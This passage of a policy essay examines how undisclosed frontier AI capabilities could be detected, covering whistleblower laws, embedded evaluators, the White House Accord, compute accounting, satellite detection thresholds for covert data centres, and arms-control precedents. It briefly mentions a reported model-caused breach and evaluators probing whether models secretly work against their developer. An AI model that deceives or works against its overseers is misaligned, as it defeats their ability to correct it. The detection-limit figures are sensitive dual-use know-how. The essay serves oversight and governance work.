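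On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incidents, which did not include the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware thinks this is why it left out the breach. Delaying publication gives the victim time to fix the weakness only if the developer has already told the victim about it.

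Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach until it read OpenAI's email, so even a victim can miss the evidence. A company that uses a secret model only to speed up its own research may have no victim. Other outside signs are ambiguous. A company that suddenly reports hundreds of software flaws may have a much stronger model, or it may just have used more people and computers.

### Employees who report

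Employees can see which models their colleagues use and what the tests found, but they risk a lot by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them. Those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

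SB 53 partly fills that gap. It bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

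Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this wording because courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, explicitly including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and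 colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Subpoenas could uncover systems that nobody had reported voluntarily.

A disclosure law would protect more employees. California's general labour law already protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. If concealing a capability were illegal, an engineer outside the safety team could report the concealment without showing that the model was dangerous.

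Private evaluators and journalists aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the two are right, SB 53 might not have protected those conversations.

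### People with security clearances

People with security clearances can't lawfully take classified information to journalists or, in practice, to California's Attorney General. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants but not the staff of intelligence agencies.

Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of those agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee or contractor can still contact the committees, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

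An urgent concern can be a serious problem in an intelligence activity, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An analyst who reported that a secret model had weak safeguards might be told that this was a policy disagreement. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after lawyers advised that it fell outside the definition. Congress received it about three weeks after the seven-day deadline.

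The law forbids agencies to retaliate, including by revoking a clearance. But courts rarely review clearance decisions, so someone who loses a clearance mostly has to appeal within the government. Employees of defence contractors have somewhat broader protection. They can tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger connected with a contract, but they still have to handle classified details through approved channels.

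### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with much of the access its employees have, so they can follow a model long before release. Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring them into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work in its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, privileged legal advice, model architecture and a few other categories. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can redact only material in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

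OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

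The difference affects how likely evaluators are to find an undisclosed model. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's internal tools and talks to its staff, so it would probably notice a model in general use. Apollo receives "selected" models and saved versions, so OpenAI could leave one out. Apollo's questions are also about whether models secretly work against their developer, and it could answer all of them without measuring how good a model is at biology.

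Evaluators who find the right model may still misjudge it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test about what happens in other settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford said evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

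Money can compromise evaluators too. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's role is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement, reported by Clubic, that evaluators not depend on it financially.

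### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In this voluntary, one-page document, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business agreed to control and monitor their models during training and use. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an internal team would check the controls, an independent external auditor would assess them, and both would report to an independent committee of the board.

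The companies met officials on 3 December and set dates, which CNA lists:

- By 31 December 2026, they form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, they "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors will start up to a month before the standards they are meant to check. If one of them found an undisclosed capability, the Accord would require a report to the board committee but not to a regulator or the public. Still, a public promise can have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about its safeguards. States are adding firmer rules, such as Illinois's audit requirement and California's process for validating AI auditors, enacted in October.

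### Records of computing use

Training a large model leaves records with the chip supplier, the data centre and the electricity company. A regulator could compare how much computing a developer's chips could have done with how much the developer says it used. At the rate in the earlier training example, 100,000 chips do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days. If declared training, research and customer use account for 60% of that, the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model above the American threshold.

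That gap would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove that a secret model existed, since broken chips or abandoned training runs could also explain it. Computing records also wouldn't reveal a dangerous capability found in an old model through better prompting, because that uses almost no extra electricity.

### What concealment would cost

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A developer that cares only about money gains by hiding a capability if

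gain from hiding it > chance of detection × fine.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue conceals a model for three months. Because its rivals don't learn that the approach works, it avoids losing 2% of that quarter's sales, or $250 million. The chance of discovery is 20%.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected fine | $0.2 million | $300 million |
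| Expected result of concealment | Gain of $249.8 million | Loss of $50 million |
| Chance of detection at which concealment stops paying | None is high enough | 17% |

The result in California would hardly change if a court counted each of the 90 days as a separate violation, because the expected fine would still be only $18 million. The EU's fine might deter this developer, but regulators seldom impose the maximum, and it is uncertain how far the Act covers a purely internal model. But revenue overstates the gain from concealment. If only half of the protected sales were profit, concealment would stop being profitable in the EU once the chance of detection reached 8%. Lawsuits and lost customers would make concealment more costly everywhere.

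A fine deters the developer only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $1.25 billion, or 2.5% of annual revenue. If the chance of detection were only 5%, it would have to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of revenue. Better detection can therefore substitute for a larger fine, and legislators may find it easier to pass measures that improve detection.

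Rewarding employees who report hidden capabilities would raise the chance of detection. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The federal AI bill offers no reward, and Legal 500 notes that the bill is meant to protect employees from retaliation. Even a 30% reward from a California fine would be at most $300,000 per violation, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked. A 10% reward from the EU's maximum fine in the example would be $150 million, a strong incentive for most people to report.

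Fines would do little to a government agency, because the money would only move from one public account to another. Congress would have to cut the agency's funds or discipline the officials responsible.

### Finding another country's project

Foreign intelligence services can look for a secret project's buildings, chips, electricity use and staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a facility must be to escape detection by these methods. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

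Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A facility a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. A computer program that Joshua Clymer tested on satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold rests mainly on that one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

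At the same operating rate as before, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to pass 10²⁶ operations. A state could therefore train what American law defines as a frontier model in less than a year, in a building near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. It could adapt a stolen model much faster, since 1,000 chips would do 10²³ operations of further training in about three days.

Deliberate concealment makes larger projects possible. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest could be traced too, which would limit a secret cluster to roughly a million chips.

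These are estimates of size, and they don't show how long a project could stay hidden. A comment on *additional research for plan a*, which covers work by the AI Futures Project, gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert project, but this is also an estimate of size and doesn't account for the chance of discovery. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement, is more reassuring. It reports that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open ones.

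If leaks, spies and satellites together had a 5% chance of exposing a project each month, it would have an even chance of staying hidden for about 13 months, long enough for capability to double three times at the four-month rate. With a 20% monthly chance of exposure, that period would fall to about three months. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they would depend heavily on how many people worked on the project.

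People are an important source because they can reveal what a building is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates intelligence from spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as feasible within a year. Its analysis of power grids is less encouraging because 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which a state might generate covertly with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records and checks of building plans for hidden rooms.

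Rivals are already looking for hidden capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says the United States has closely monitored China's AI progress since about 2015. But intelligence agencies usually keep their findings secret to protect their sources, so a government may know about a rival's hidden model for years without its own public learning of it.

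### What arms-control declarations missed

Under arms-control treaties, states have often declared what they possess so that inspectors could check it. Iraq declared nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected it regularly. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, run partly at a site they had been inspecting, only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency had mainly checked that Iraq's declarations were correct, not that they were complete. States that choose to adopt a stronger agreement from 1997 declare more and let inspectors visit places they have not declared.

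An accident and a defector revealed more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than two decades of declarations did. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

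Declarations can still help expose a secret programme. When a state has submitted what it says is a full list of its facilities, inspectors who find another one can accuse it of a breach without first proving what the facility was for. South Africa opened its records after giving up its bombs, and inspectors could then check its account against years of production data. That check required cooperation, which a government still hiding a programme won't give.

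AI may be harder to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) warns that states will probably accept less costly checks for AI while they treat its security as a low priority. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that seeking more assurance of compliance may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubt. An inspector who can see enough of a training run to confirm its size may also learn how the developer made it efficient.

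### A draft treaty and a dialogue

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. The rules for a training run would depend on its size:

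- Up to 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must get approval from coalition authorities, which monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden.

The treaty would ban every new model of the size that California and New York regulate. Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

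Members would look for existing chips using compulsory reporting, supply records, power monitoring, intelligence and inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Members would also interview researchers and run whistleblower programmes to check that nobody was working on forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

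Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one way their draft agreement could fail. Better algorithms make failure more likely, since the computing needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ operations at signing would take about 10²³ two years later. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, which is a much heavier burden than a duty to disclose. It also requires political will that Scher and colleagues admit doesn't exist.

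A narrower agreement could keep the inspections but drop the ban. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could be able to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. In one scheme, that effort includes installing special hardware.

The United States and China have agreed to something much smaller, a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US announced both after Trump met President Xi in September 2026, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two countries' dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't oblige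 either government to disclose a new capability to the other.
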